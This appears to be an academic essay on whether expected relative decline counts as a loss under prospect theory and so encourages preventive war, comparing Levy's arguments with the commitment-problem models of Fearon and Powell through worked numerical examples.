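# Expected Decline, Reference Points and Preventive War

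## Reference points, losses and preventive war: the basic ideas

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is a psychological theory of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. One of its best-known claims is that people who see themselves as losing will often take gambles they would refuse if they saw themselves as winning. Scholars of international relations have used this claim to explain why states that are losing ground to a rival sometimes attack it. But leaders who start a war for this reason usually still hold most of what they fear losing, and the decline is mainly a forecast. The explanation therefore depends on whether a forecast loss can make leaders gamble as if they were already losing.

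Whether leaders see an expected decline as a loss depends on what they compare the future with. Leaders who compare it with what their state has today count the decline as a loss before it happens, but those who already take the decline for granted may not.

### Preventive war and preemption

Relative decline is a fall in a state's power compared with a rival's. A country whose economy grows by 2 per cent a year is still in relative decline if its rival's grows by 6 per cent. Preventive war is war begun to stop an expected shift in power towards a rival. The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up its logic as "better now than later". Leaders expect that a stronger rival will demand more, that they will have less to bargain with, and that they will fight any later war on worse terms. The immediate quarrel matters less than the shift in power, and Silverstone likewise distinguishes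 preventive war from wars over concrete issues.

Preemption means striking first against an attack thought to be imminent. A preemptor believes that war is coming whatever happens and wants the advantage of the first blow. A state that fights preventively may face no attack for years. According to Levy, preemptors do not want war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Who fires first is therefore a poor guide to whether a war is preemptive or preventive. On Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block the rise of Russia, yet insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, and provoking the other side into moving first can shift the blame.

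Some writers extend the term further, to wars fought to protect a state's prestige or to rescue a failing international order. Levy objects that this groups too many causes under one name, and he limits the term to shifts in relative military power. He also doubts that the preventive motive has ever been sufficient to produce a war, and can think of no case where it was. A psychological theory of preventive war can therefore explain, at most, why the motive was stronger in some governments than in others. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

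The motive for preventive war does not depend on any special psychology. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power. This commitment problem can make war attractive even to a rival whose leaders weigh gains and losses evenly. To be useful, prospect theory would have to add something to this explanation.

### How prospect theory values gains and losses

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, says that a person values each outcome by the final position it leaves them in, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory, people instead judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. For example, two people who each have $30,000 tonight are in the same final position, but if one had $20,000 this morning and the other had $40,000, the first has a gain and the second a loss. Someone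 who sees all the available outcomes as below the reference point is in a loss frame.

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so going from no loss to a loss of 50 hurts more than going from a loss of 50 to a loss of 100.

Diminishing sensitivity makes gambling attractive when people face losses. Suppose someone must choose between losing 50 for certain and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is the same, but the second 50 hurts less than the first, so losing 100 is less than twice as bad as losing 50, and the gamble looks better. With gains, the same property favours caution, because a second 50 adds less pleasure than the first.

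Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured both properties. They had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between each of a series of gambles and a range of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The median student treated an even chance of winning $100 as worth $36, well below its average of $50. An even chance of losing $100 was equivalent to a sure loss of $42, so the median student would gamble rather than accept a certain loss of $45. When the probability of the gain or loss was one half or more, all 25 students were mostly cautious with gains and mostly risk-seeking with losses. Loss aversion appeared in gambles that mixed gains and losses. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202.

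From these choices Tversky and Kahneman estimated a value function, a formula that turns a gain or loss into its subjective worth:

- a gain of x is worth x^0.88
- a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity. An exponent of 1 would make the function a straight line on each side of the reference point, so 0.88 bends it only slightly. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Both figures are medians across the 25 students, who chose among sums of a few hundred dollars at most and received $25 whatever they chose.

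Applying these ideas to a cabinet deciding on war is a large step. Brown's reading notes, *Levy prospect theory rational choice and international relations*, quote Levy's caution that psychologists developed and tested them for individuals, "not on groups". The function is best read as a precise statement of the theory that lets us work out its implications, not as a measurement of how any government thinks.

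### Where the reference point might lie

The formula takes a gain or loss as its input, so using it requires a reference point from which to measure that gain or loss. Prospect theory has no rule for choosing one. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) traces this problem to before the theory, when the economist Harry Markowitz built a similar analysis around "customary wealth" in 1952 and admitted that he had no formula for calculating it when it differed from present wealth. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1991 that the reference point is usually a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can also influence it.

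For a state in decline there are four main candidates, close to the list that Collins, in *Reference dependence*, gives for individuals:

- **Present position.** Leaders measure from what the state has now. This is the status quo reference point, and it is the usual assumption.
- **Past position.** Leaders measure from what the state used to have, as when a government still counts a province that it lost a generation ago.
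- **Expectation.** Leaders measure from what they recently expected the state to have, an idea that economists later built into a full theory.
- **Aspiration.** Leaders measure from a goal, which may be a position that the state has never held.

The choice of reference point changes what the theory predicts. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, point out that economists have used several reference points to explain different findings, and that the resulting predictions contradict one another. A person who measures from the present will usually turn down a modest bet that could either win or lose money. But someone who has recently lost money and still measures from their earlier position may accept an unfavourable bet for the chance of recovering the loss. Researchers have found this second behaviour among small investors and homeowners, and economists explain it by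 supposing that these people use a past reference point.

Baillon and colleagues complain that such theories cannot be tested rigorously when the reference point is unspecified. A historian who knows that a government attacked may be tempted to look for a reference point that makes its situation count as a loss, and can usually find one in past glories or unmet ambitions. The explanation is convincing only if there is some reason, apart from the attack itself, to think that the leaders judged their situation against that reference point.

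### A declining state at 200

Suppose a single index measures a state's position relative to its rival, and the state is now at 200. If it waits, it will certainly fall to 150. If it goes to war, it has an even chance of staying at 200 or falling to 95. The average result of war is 147.5, slightly worse than waiting, so leaders who cared only about the average would wait.

Now let the leaders measure from 200, the status quo, and apply the 1992 value function.

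| Outcome | Position | Change from 200 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 150 | −50 | −70.4 |
| War goes well | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| War goes badly | 95 | −105 | −135.2 |
| War overall (even chance of each) | 147.5 on average | −52.5 on average | −67.6 |

Waiting is worth about −70.4 to the state and war about −67.6, so the state fights even though war has the worse average outcome.

The leaders choose war because of diminishing sensitivity, not loss aversion. A loss of 105 is more than twice as large as a loss of 50 but, on this function, less than twice as bad. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice because every outcome lies at or below 200, so the multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options and cancels out. The leaders would still choose war with a multiplier of 1 or 10.

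The tilt is also small. Under the value function, with 200 as the reference point, the war is as bad as a certain fall to about 152.2. Whether the leaders used the value function or the plain average, they would wait if waiting meant a fall to 160 and fight if it meant a fall to 140. The loss frame changes the decision only when waiting leads to a value between 147.5 and 152.2, and the example was deliberately set in that range. A more sharply curved function would widen the range. Still, most wars by declining states could fall outside it, and in those cases a decision to fight would not be evidence for prospect theory in particular.

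The calculation leaves out probability weighting, the part of the theory in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Kőszegi and Rabin also leave it out of their model, for simplicity. Including it here would make war somewhat more attractive. All 25 students in the 1992 experiment gave an even chance of loss a weight below one half. With the median estimate the weight is about 0.45, which would raise the value of war from −67.6 to about −61.4. For a war with a small chance of catastrophe, probability weighting would have a larger effect and would make war less attractive. When the probability of loss was one in ten or less, the students made the cautious choice about 80 per cent of the time.

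A more serious simplification is that the example treats the fall to 150 as certain. Levy stresses that waiting is also a gamble, because leaders cannot know how far their position will slip, what the rival will want once it is stronger, or whether war will eventually come. Suppose that waiting gave an even chance of holding at 200 or falling to 100. The average would still be 150, but the value of waiting, measured from 200, would rise to about −64.7. That is higher than the value of war, so the leaders would wait. A loss frame favours the riskier option, so it pushes leaders towards war only if war is riskier than waiting. Whether it is riskier in a real crisis has to be established from the evidence, and declining governments may well have differed in how they judged it.

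Even with the certain fall restored, the decision to fight depends on measuring outcomes from 200. Suppose the leaders instead measure from an aspiration of 250. Waiting is then a loss of 100, worth about −129.5, and war is an even chance of losing 50 or 155, worth about −130.4, so they wait. They feel a much greater loss than before, but the value curve is nearly straight this far below the reference point, so they prefer the option with the better average outcome. A higher aspiration alone need not make a declining state more willing to gamble.

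Lowering the reference point has a different effect. With the same positions and odds as in the table, leaders who had fully absorbed the forecast might measure gains and losses from 150. Waiting would then bring no loss, while war would offer a possible gain of 50 against a possible loss of 55. Loss aversion, which cancelled out before, would now count against fighting.

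## 1987 to 2006: how expected decline causes war without a loss frame

Between 1987 and 2006, political scientists worked out in detail how expected decline can lead to war without any special psychology. They began with a set of conditions and later built a mathematical model of bargaining.

### What strengthens the preventive motive

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treated the preventive motive as a link between a shift in power and the outbreak of war. Leaders' perception of the trend matters more than the actual trend. Two governments can even have preventive motives against each other if one has misread the trend or if they measure power differently.

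Levy proposed that the strength of the motive depends mainly on four expectations:

- how fast the state's military power will decline
- how far behind its rival it will end up
- how likely a later war is
- how likely the state is to win a war now at an acceptable cost

He thinks the last of these explains why weak states rarely fight preventively. But its effect has limits. Although a state with an enormous lead over a small, growing rival would almost certainly win, it has less reason to attack because it faces no immediate threat.

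Instead of going to war, a declining state can look for allies or try to revive its economy. Levy's working hypothesis was that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security, because alliances tend not to last and do nothing about the source of the rival's growth. Economic revival takes years, so it suits a state that is not yet in much danger. In his later article, Levy adds that a fast shift in power leaves less time for either remedy. Leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise may also judge by how fast it is rising.

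Psychology had a small role in the 1987 article. Levy listed leaders' attitude to risk among the influences on the motive, along with the army's influence on policy and the government's troubles at home. In his notes he cited Kahneman and Tversky for the claim that losses weigh more than gains, and he took the status quo as the reference point from which people judge. He also inferred that a rising state with a near-certain gain ahead of it should avoid a risky war. Prospect theory became much more prominent in his later work, but none of the four expectations depends on it.

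### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

Levy's conditions don't explain why two governments would fail to agree on terms that account for a shift in power if both can see it happening. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful settlement should leave both states better off than fighting.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) answered with the commitment problem. In his model, the two states agree about how strong each is and understand each other's motives perfectly. The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate later in return for peace now. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its weakened rival will do better to give way than to fight. No higher government can enforce the earlier promise. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) stresses that the rising state may sincerely want to bind itself today. Even so, both sides know that it will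 later have no reason to keep its word.

On this account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. Fearon gives the example of Iraq, which seized Kuwait in 1990. He argues that even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of oil would have given it great bargaining power. Levy's 1987 list, by contrast, includes the likelihood of a later war among its four main expectations. In Fearon's model the later war never happens, because a declining state that waits concedes. Assurances that the rival will never attack therefore do not answer this argument for preventive war, which Slantchev thinks discussions of the subject often miss.

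The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, its rival would gain no leverage by growing stronger, and the declining state would have no need to fight now. The rising state might also limit its new strength or give some of it away. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them.

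### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 in every period, forever. Each values the next period 0.9 times as much as the present one, so the whole series of pies is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, the winner takes every pie from then on. The declining state would win today with probability 0.7, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1 whether it wins or loses. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to that state.

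If the state waits, its chance of winning changes to p next period and stays there. A war at that point would be worth 10p − 1 to it. The rising state makes the demands in Fearon's model, so it will leave its rival exactly that much. That future is worth 0.9 × (10p − 1) today. To make peace more attractive, the rising state can also give up its share of the present pie, but the whole pie is worth only 1.

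The highest possible payoff from peace is then 1 + 0.9 × (10p − 1), or 0.1 + 9p. This is less than 6 whenever p is below about 0.656.

| Chance of winning next period | Share of each later pie | Best possible peace | War now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 6.40 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.66 | 0.56 | 6.04 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 5.95 | 6 | Fight |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 6 | Fight |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.60 | 6 | Fight |

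A drop in strength of about four and a half percentage points is enough to cause a war, because the drop is permanent but the compensation is limited to today's pie. With no shift in power, the declining state would accept 0.6 of each pie, so an offer of the whole pie today gives it a bonus of 0.4. Each percentage point of lost strength reduces its share of every later pie by 0.01, a total loss of 0.09, so a drop of about four and a half points uses up the bonus.

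Both sides would still prefer some peaceful agreements to war. If war costs the rising state 1 as well, then in the last row of the table a fixed split of 0.65 to the declining state and 0.35 to its rival would be worth 6.5 and 3.5, compared with 6 and 2 from war now. One period later, though, the declining state would settle for 0.4 of each pie rather than fight, so its rival could demand 0.6 and get it. Because the declining state expects this, it has no reason to sign.

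The calculation does not depend on a reference point. The state is risk-neutral, so it values a war that offers a 70 per cent chance of 9 and a 30 per cent chance of −1 the same as a certain 6. Its leaders compare two totals and choose the larger, whether the state held nine-tenths of the pie last year or three-tenths, and whether they had long expected the decline or had only just learned of it.

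### How large the shift must be, and how fast

The threshold of 0.656 depends heavily on which state keeps the savings from avoiding war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyses a version in which the declining state makes the offers, giving its rival just enough to prevent a war and keeping the rest. With the numbers above, and a war cost of 1 for each side, the future would be worth 10p + 1 to the declining state instead of 10p − 1. It would then fight only if its chance of winning were about to fall below roughly 0.456, a drop of 24 points instead of 4.5.

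Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, war now would give the two states 6 and 2 out of a total of 10, so the surplus is 2. Powell measures the shift as the increase in what the rising state could secure by fighting, with next period's amount discounted. When that increase exceeds 2, even the most the rising state could credibly promise is too little to dissuade the declining state from war.

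Whether a more destructive war would discourage prevention depends on which state makes the offers. If war costs each side 3 instead of 1, the threshold barely moves when the rising state makes them, from 0.656 to 0.633. War now is less attractive, but so is the later peace, because the declining state will accept worse terms to avoid a costlier war. When the declining state makes the offers, the threshold falls from 0.456 to 0.033, and it will tolerate almost any decline. Real bargaining presumably falls between these two versions, so the model does not give a single figure for how much decline is enough to cause war.

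In Powell's own model, war destroys a fraction of the pie instead of subtracting a fixed amount from each side's payoff. For very patient states, his condition for war is that the drop in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the pie that survives, exceeds the fraction destroyed. A drop of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the pie, but the drop must exceed 25 points if war destroys a fifth.

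Whether decline causes war depends on its speed as well as its size. In the version in which the rising state makes the demands, the declining state fights if its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in a single period. If the same fall happens in five steps of 0.04, there is no war, because at each step the rising state can concede enough to keep the peace for another period. At the first step it must concede 96 per cent of the current pie, but it recovers this later. This supports Levy's decision to list the rate of decline separately from its final extent.

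So does patience. If the next period counted only 0.8 as much as the present one, the threshold would fall from 0.656 to 0.575, because leaders who care less about the future have less to fear from decline. In Slantchev's version, which has two periods and no discounting, war requires a much steeper decline. A state whose chance of winning is about to fall from three-quarters to one-third will fight only if the two sides' combined costs of war are below a sixth of one period's pie. Levy's later article similarly suggests that elected leaders may look less far ahead, and that they can leave the consequences of delay to their successors but would have to answer for a war themselves.

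### Deep and inevitable decline

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) builds a theory of great-power war on the same fear of the future and applies it to the two world wars and the Cold War. Copeland argues that major wars typically begin with a state that is still militarily strong but expects its decline to be deep and inevitable. Leaders consider decline inevitable when they see no reform, alliance or arms programme that would stop it. The states most likely to reach that conclusion lead in military strength but trail in economic strength and in the population and resources that support future growth, so their economies cannot sustain their military lead.

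The number of great powers also matters in Copeland's theory. When there are several, a state that weakens itself by attacking one rival risks becoming vulnerable to the others, so it needs a clear military lead before war makes sense. When there are only two, no strong third state can exploit its exhaustion. Levy, drawing on Copeland, adds that a declining state among several powers is more likely to find allies against its rival. He considers Copeland's theory more fully integrated than the separate hypotheses that make up most of the literature.

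In the small model, a deeper decline can justify war at a lower probability, so the effects of depth and inevitability should depend on each other. Suppose the chance of winning might fall from 0.7 to 0.5 or might stay where it is. A neutral state that could be offered the whole pie today would fight if it thought the fall more than about 22 per cent likely. If the chance might fall only to 0.65, the state would fight only if it thought the fall more than about 89 per cent likely.

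Copeland's states are rational and want security, and a risk-neutral state doing the same arithmetic would make the same decision. His cases are therefore not distinctive support for prospect theory, even though "deep and inevitable decline" sounds like a description of leaders in a loss frame. Finding that desperate-sounding leaders started a war when their prospects were bleakest is consistent with both explanations.

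### What a loss frame would have to add

Fearon argued that we cannot judge how much irrational causes of war matter until we know what rational states would do in the same position. The model gives a rough standard for this, and a loss frame could help explain wars in which the expected shift was too small to cause war in the model. For example, a state whose chance of winning is about to slip from 0.7 to 0.68 can be offered a peace worth 6.22, against 6 for war. If it fights instead, its leaders may have valued the gamble above its average payoff, as people in a loss frame often do.

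Weak states that gamble at long odds could be more revealing. With a 0.3 chance of winning today, war is worth only 2, and a neutral state would choose it over the best possible peace only if its chance were about to fall below roughly 0.21. If the chance were falling only to 0.25, war would have a worse average outcome than peace, as it did for the state at 200. Levy calls Japan in 1941 an important exception to the rule that weaker states seldom fight preventively.

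Whether a shift was "too small" is hard to judge because the model measures power by the chance of winning, which no statistic on armies or economies records directly. Levy points out that limited shifts can provoke an attack when they take the rival past a military threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Such a step may barely change an index of national strength but greatly change what the rival can demand. A war that followed it would fit the commitment problem well.

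Risk-seeking alone does not explain why the two sides fail to settle. Powell shows that as long as war is destructive, there are agreements that even risk-seeking states would prefer to it. In principle, they could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction, if each could trust the other to accept the result. A loss frame would therefore have to work alongside the commitment problem, by making leaders fight over smaller shifts in power than risk-neutral leaders would.

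When the commitment problem alone cannot explain a war, private information may help explain it without a loss frame. Governments often know things about their own strength or resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone produced the war of 1914. He thinks it is more likely that this logic made German leaders readier to run risks in a crisis that also involved private information. To attribute a war to a loss frame, a historian would need evidence of what the leaders thought their chances of winning were, how far they expected those chances to fall, and what terms they believed they could get by waiting.

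## 1992 to 2011: the claim that expected decline counts as a loss

Prospect theory played only a small part in Levy's 1987 account of preventive war. In 1992, political scientists began applying the theory systematically to foreign policy, and in 2011 Levy used it to argue that declining states may find preventive war more attractive than the American strategist Bernard Brodie had thought. Much of the early work dealt with losses that leaders had already suffered or were about to suffer, whereas Levy's 2011 claim concerned a decline that might take years.

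### From losses in a crisis to losses in the future

*The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (Jervis, 1992) applied the theory to crises that could escalate into war. According to *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 1998), Jervis suggested that leaders would tend to order a pre-emptive strike when, under expected utility theory, they would cut their losses. Cutting losses implies that the reference point is the state's position before the crisis and that the loss is already happening or imminent, so the argument does not require a leader to look ten years ahead.

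*The Impact of Prospect Theory on International Relations Theory*, by Farnham, Levy and colleagues, contains Jervis's essay, two essays by Levy and three case studies. The case studies cover Franklin Roosevelt's decisions during the Munich crisis of 1938, Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, and Soviet policy towards Syria in 1966 and 1967. The case studies generally supported the theory, but none of them concerned a preventive war. In the Iranian case the loss had already occurred, since Iran had held the hostages for more than five months by the time of the rescue attempt.

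In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), Levy summarized hypotheses from his 1992 and 1996 articles. One is that leaders take more risks to maintain their state's position and reputation, and their own support at home, than to improve them. Here the reference point is the present position, and the loss is threatened but has not yet happened. Another is that leaders who have already lost territory, reputation or support are slow to accept the loss and take excessive risks to recover what they had, so their reference point is a past position. In *The Implications of Framing and Loss Aversion for International Conflict* (2000), Levy returned to the risks that leaders take to keep their current positions.

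In *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, Taliaferro (2004) combined prospect theory with defensive realism, the view that states mainly want security, to explain why great powers intervene in regions that do not directly threaten their homelands. His balance-of-risk theory attributes these interventions to leaders' aversion to losing relative power, status or prestige. Leaders often persist as losses mount, and even take risks against other great powers to keep a failing intervention going.

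Taliaferro's two claims seem to need different reference points. Leaders who intervene to prevent a loss of power are probably measuring from a position the state still holds, so the loss is a forecast. Leaders who persist after heavy losses may still be measuring from where they stood before the intervention, so at least part of the loss would be in the past. *Balancing Risks* (2004) covers both situations. Its cases include the Moroccan crises that Germany began in 1905 and 1911, the American war in Korea, and Japan's path from its war in China to its decision to fight the United States.

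### The argument for preventive war

Brodie wrote in 1973 that politicians do not normally gamble at unlimited stakes for a "highly speculative long-term gain". In his 2011 commentary, Levy answered with findings that people tend to take risks when they face losses, that political leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep their current positions, and that leaders in international crises often conclude that all their options are bad. He inferred that preventive war might appeal to declining states more than Brodie suggested, and gave Japan's attack in 1941 as an example. He added that people seem to discount future losses less than future gains, which would make a distant decline weigh more heavily.

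Brodie and Levy disagree about how politicians behave partly because they describe the same gamble from different reference points. In the example from the first section, a state at 200 will fall to 150 if it waits, while war offers an even chance of staying at 200 or falling to 95. Brodie's word "gain" suits leaders who measure from 150. They see staying at 200 as a gain of 50, but they value the war as a whole at about −22.6 and waiting at zero, so they wait. Leaders who measure from 200 see staying there as avoiding a loss, so they fight.

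Levy's conclusion needs three assumptions:

1. Leaders keep measuring from the state's present position, even though they expect to lose it.
2. They treat the decline that waiting would bring as a sure loss.
3. They see war as a gamble that might avoid this loss.

If all three hold, people's usual tendency to take risks when facing losses favours war. But the findings Levy cites do not establish any of the three for a decline that is still years away. A leader who takes risks to keep a position may be responding to an immediate challenge, as in Jervis's crises. A leader who thinks every option is bad may see waiting as just as much of a gamble as fighting.

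### Adjusting to gains and losses

Levy thought the present position was a natural reference point when a situation is static and everyone can see what the status quo is. He was less sure about changing situations, because they have no stable status quo. Someone making a series of choices might compare the latest outcome with where they stood at the beginning, or with where they stand now. A declining state's situation is changing by definition, so the usual assumption that the present position is the reference point is least secure in the case that is central to the theory of preventive war.

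Experiments did suggest that people adjust to gains much faster than to losses. They treat something new as their own almost at once. Someone who has just acquired an item will often refuse an offer higher than they would ever have paid for it, and typical selling prices are about twice typical buying prices. After a series of gains, people therefore see a setback as a loss and take risks to avoid it. After a series of losses, they tend to keep measuring from where they began and take risks to get back there.

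Two states that are both at 200 today could therefore have different reference points. One that has recently risen from 150 would already measure gains and losses from 200, while one that has fallen from 250 might still measure them from 250. The table applies the 1992 value function to both states and adds a more ambitious war, which has an even chance of restoring the state to 250 or reducing it to 45.

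| Option | Average position | Value measured from 200 | Value measured from 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (150 for certain) | 150 | −70.4 | −129.5 |
| War to hold on (200 or 95) | 147.5 | −67.6 | −130.4 |
| War to recover (250 or 45) | 147.5 | −79.6 | −121.8 |

The state that has risen would fight to hold on to 200 but would rather wait than gamble on reaching 250. The state that has fallen would make the opposite choices. Each prefers the war that could bring it exactly to its reference point, because the first units of loss hurt most and only that war could avoid loss entirely.

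Levy called this pull a "reference point bias". He argued that what economists call "status quo bias", the tendency to leave things as they are, is the form this bias takes when people measure gains and losses from their present position, and that it then has a stabilizing effect. That need not be true of a declining state, because its leaders cannot keep the status quo by leaving things alone. If they are attached to their present position, they may start a war to preserve it.

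The uneven speed of adjustment gives some support to the first assumption in Levy's argument. If people cling to an old position after losing it, they may well cling to it when they only expect to lose it. But this extrapolates from the evidence, because the findings Levy describes concern gains and losses that people had already experienced. A government that foresees fifteen years of decline also has fifteen years to get used to the idea, even if it adjusts slowly, and the theory doesn't specify how fast it should adjust. Levy described the framing of reference points as poorly understood and basically unexplored.

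### Finding the reference point without using the decision

In the same 1997 article, Levy called prospect theory "a reference-dependent theory without a theory of the reference point". He thought it conceivable that how leaders frame a problem explains more about foreign policy than how they then weigh their options.

If a historian's only evidence that a government saw its decline as a loss is that it attacked, the explanation is circular. Levy thought that a theory used this way cannot be tested and explains nothing.

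Levy gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who refused to withdraw after invading Kuwait in 1990 despite American and United Nations threats. Saddam may have adjusted quickly to his conquest, so that giving up Kuwait would have felt like a loss, and he was willing to take a dangerous gamble to avoid it. Or he may have kept comparing his options with his position before the invasion, found that position unacceptable, and judged the risk of war tolerable. Both accounts predict that he would refuse to withdraw, so choosing between them requires evidence, beyond the refusal itself, of how he saw the problem.

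Leaders' statements are also an imperfect guide to how they frame decisions. Levy points out that people in government try to influence how their colleagues frame a decision. A minister who already wants war may describe the future as a string of losses because that is most likely to persuade the cabinet. The preference for war then produces the frame, which reverses the causation in the theory. Levy also credits Jervis with the warning that something else may cause both. For example, a deep distrust of the rival could lead a minister to see decline as a loss and, separately, to favour war.

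Evidence from before anyone proposed war would avoid much of this difficulty. Military plans and budget forecasts often contain a baseline. Years of planning around a smaller share of power, treated as normal, would suggest that officials had absorbed the decline, whereas describing each fall below the present level as a shortfall to make good would suggest that they were still measuring from the present. Private papers are better evidence than speeches because their writers have less reason to perform. The same leaders' other choices would also help, since leaders who saw the present balance of power as their baseline should also have resisted small concessions and taken risks in other areas to preserve it.

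The views of ministers who opposed the war are especially useful because, if they described the decline in the same terms as those who wanted to fight, the language of loss was probably more than a debating tactic. But a shared reference point would not explain why the two groups disagreed. The historian would have to look for another difference, such as their estimates of the chance of victory.

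Levy thought that frames exist in individual minds, so historians should not look for a single reference point for a whole cabinet. Where one person dominates, as in Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, that person's frame may be enough to explain the decision. In other governments, discussion can push a group towards more risk or more caution than its members would have chosen alone. Leaders who do not feel a loss themselves may also have an interest in acting as if they did, if voters punish losses more than they reward gains.

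Levy argued in 1992 that anyone using prospect theory to explain a case should show that it does better than a straightforward calculation of expected value. In 1997 he still thought such comparisons would eventually be necessary, but he considered it too early to make them the main task. He doubted that the records of international politics could show which explanation was better, and thought experimenters were better placed to find out. That is a reasonable view of a young research programme, but it means that his 2011 statement about preventive war was closer to a hypothesis than to a finding about past wars.

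### Waiting is also a gamble

The second and third assumptions, that decline is a sure loss and that war is the gamble, create a choice that resembles the usual one in psychology experiments, between a certain outcome and a lottery with known odds. People also give extra weight to outcomes they consider certain, so leaders convinced that decline was inevitable would have another reason to avoid it.

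Leaders rarely face a choice of this kind. Levy observed in 1997 that they usually have two risky options, since both doing nothing and a negotiated agreement can go wrong. He had already argued in 1992 that if delay is the riskier option, a state willing to take risks should delay.

The first section gave one case in which an uncertain future led the state at 200 to wait. In the table below, waiting always leads to an average position of 150, but the two equally likely outcomes become more spread out. War still offers an even chance of 200 or 95, and leaders measure every outcome from 200.

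| Result of waiting | Value of waiting | Value of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for certain | −70.4 | −67.6 | Fight |
| 175 or 125 | −69.4 | −67.6 | Fight |
| 190 or 110 | −67.5 | −67.6 | Practically tied |
| 210 or 90 | −66.6 | −67.6 | Wait |
| 225 or 75 | −70.3 | −67.6 | Fight |

As uncertainty about the future grows, the case for war weakens and then disappears. Leaders in a loss frame seek risk, which led them to fight when decline was certain. When waiting could leave the state at 210 or 90, it is a bigger gamble than the war, so the same taste for risk leads them to wait, even though they are no less worried about decline.

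The last row is different because the good outcome is well above the reference point. The possible gain of 25 adds little value, while the larger possible loss subtracts a lot. So Levy's rule that risk-seeking leaders should choose the riskier option works best when even the good outcomes are at most slightly better than what the state has today. This is probably true of many declining states, which can realistically hope at best to hold their position.

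War can also be the safer option. Suppose a short, limited war would certainly end in a settlement at 150, while waiting would give an even chance of 200 or 95. The numbers in the first row would then apply with the labels reversed, and leaders would wait even though waiting had the worse average outcome. A government that expects a quick, predictable victory over a rival whose future is hard to foresee may see its choice in much this way, and a loss frame would then discourage it from going to war.

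Levy doubted that researchers can usually tell which option was riskier. Each option's consequences stretch years ahead and depend on what other governments do. The theory depends on how the leaders themselves saw the options, so a historian would want to know whether they regarded decline as certain or as one of several possibilities. Copeland's states come closest to meeting the second assumption because they consider their decline inevitable rather than merely fearing it.

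Levy notes that people's willingness to take risks to avoid losses may break down when the possible loss is catastrophic, as defeat in a major war can be. The size of the stakes may also matter. He describes an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which Chinese students could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session. Small payments changed their attitude to risk very little, but large ones had some effect. Levy concludes from many such studies that the main findings of prospect theory have survived attempts to explain them away, but he finds it much harder to say whether they apply to governments.

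### When is a risk excessive?

Levy hypothesized that leaders take "excessive" risks, by which he meant more risk than an expected-value calculation would predict. O'Neill objected that this calculation usually has no clear meaning in international politics. We can judge whether someone has taken too great a risk for money by comparing the gamble with its average payoff in dollars. This works because the step from $2 to $3 is the same size as the step from $5 to $6. A leader deciding whether to go to war cares about territory, reputation and support at home, and no scale measures all of these in equal units.

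The example depends on such a scale. War is the worse option on average in it because 147.5 is less than 150. But suppose the positions and odds stay the same, and we instead measure a state's power to extract concessions, which we assume rises with the square of its position on the index. Waiting would then give the state 22,500 units of this power. War would give it an even chance of 40,000 or 9,025, an average of about 24,500. Leaders who cared only about their average bargaining power would now fight, even without a loss frame.

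O'Neill made a similar point about Jervis's suggestion that leaders strike when, under the standard model, they should cut their losses. Expected utility theory does not specify how much a leader ought to value peace, victory or defeat, so it cannot by itself determine when a leader ought to give way. He also warned against treating the choice of an uncertain option as proof that someone likes risk. Even a cautious person will take a gamble if its possible rewards are large enough.

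Hindsight adds to the problem. According to O'Neill, most of the actions that researchers using prospect theory had called risky had turned out badly. A researcher might study John F. Kennedy's support for the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, but not his blockade of the island during the missile crisis. For the same reason, researchers could favor psychological explanations for failed wars by declining states, even if the decisions to fight were sensible given what leaders knew at the time.

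One remedy O'Neill proposed is to compare people with one another, or with themselves at an earlier date. If two leaders face the same choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, the one more willing to take risks will accept a lower chance of success. Psychologists had already used this approach without a scale of happiness or success. In one study, students read about a woman who could become a doctor with a secure income or go to music school in the hope of doing what she loved. They said how likely success in music would have to be before they would recommend music school.

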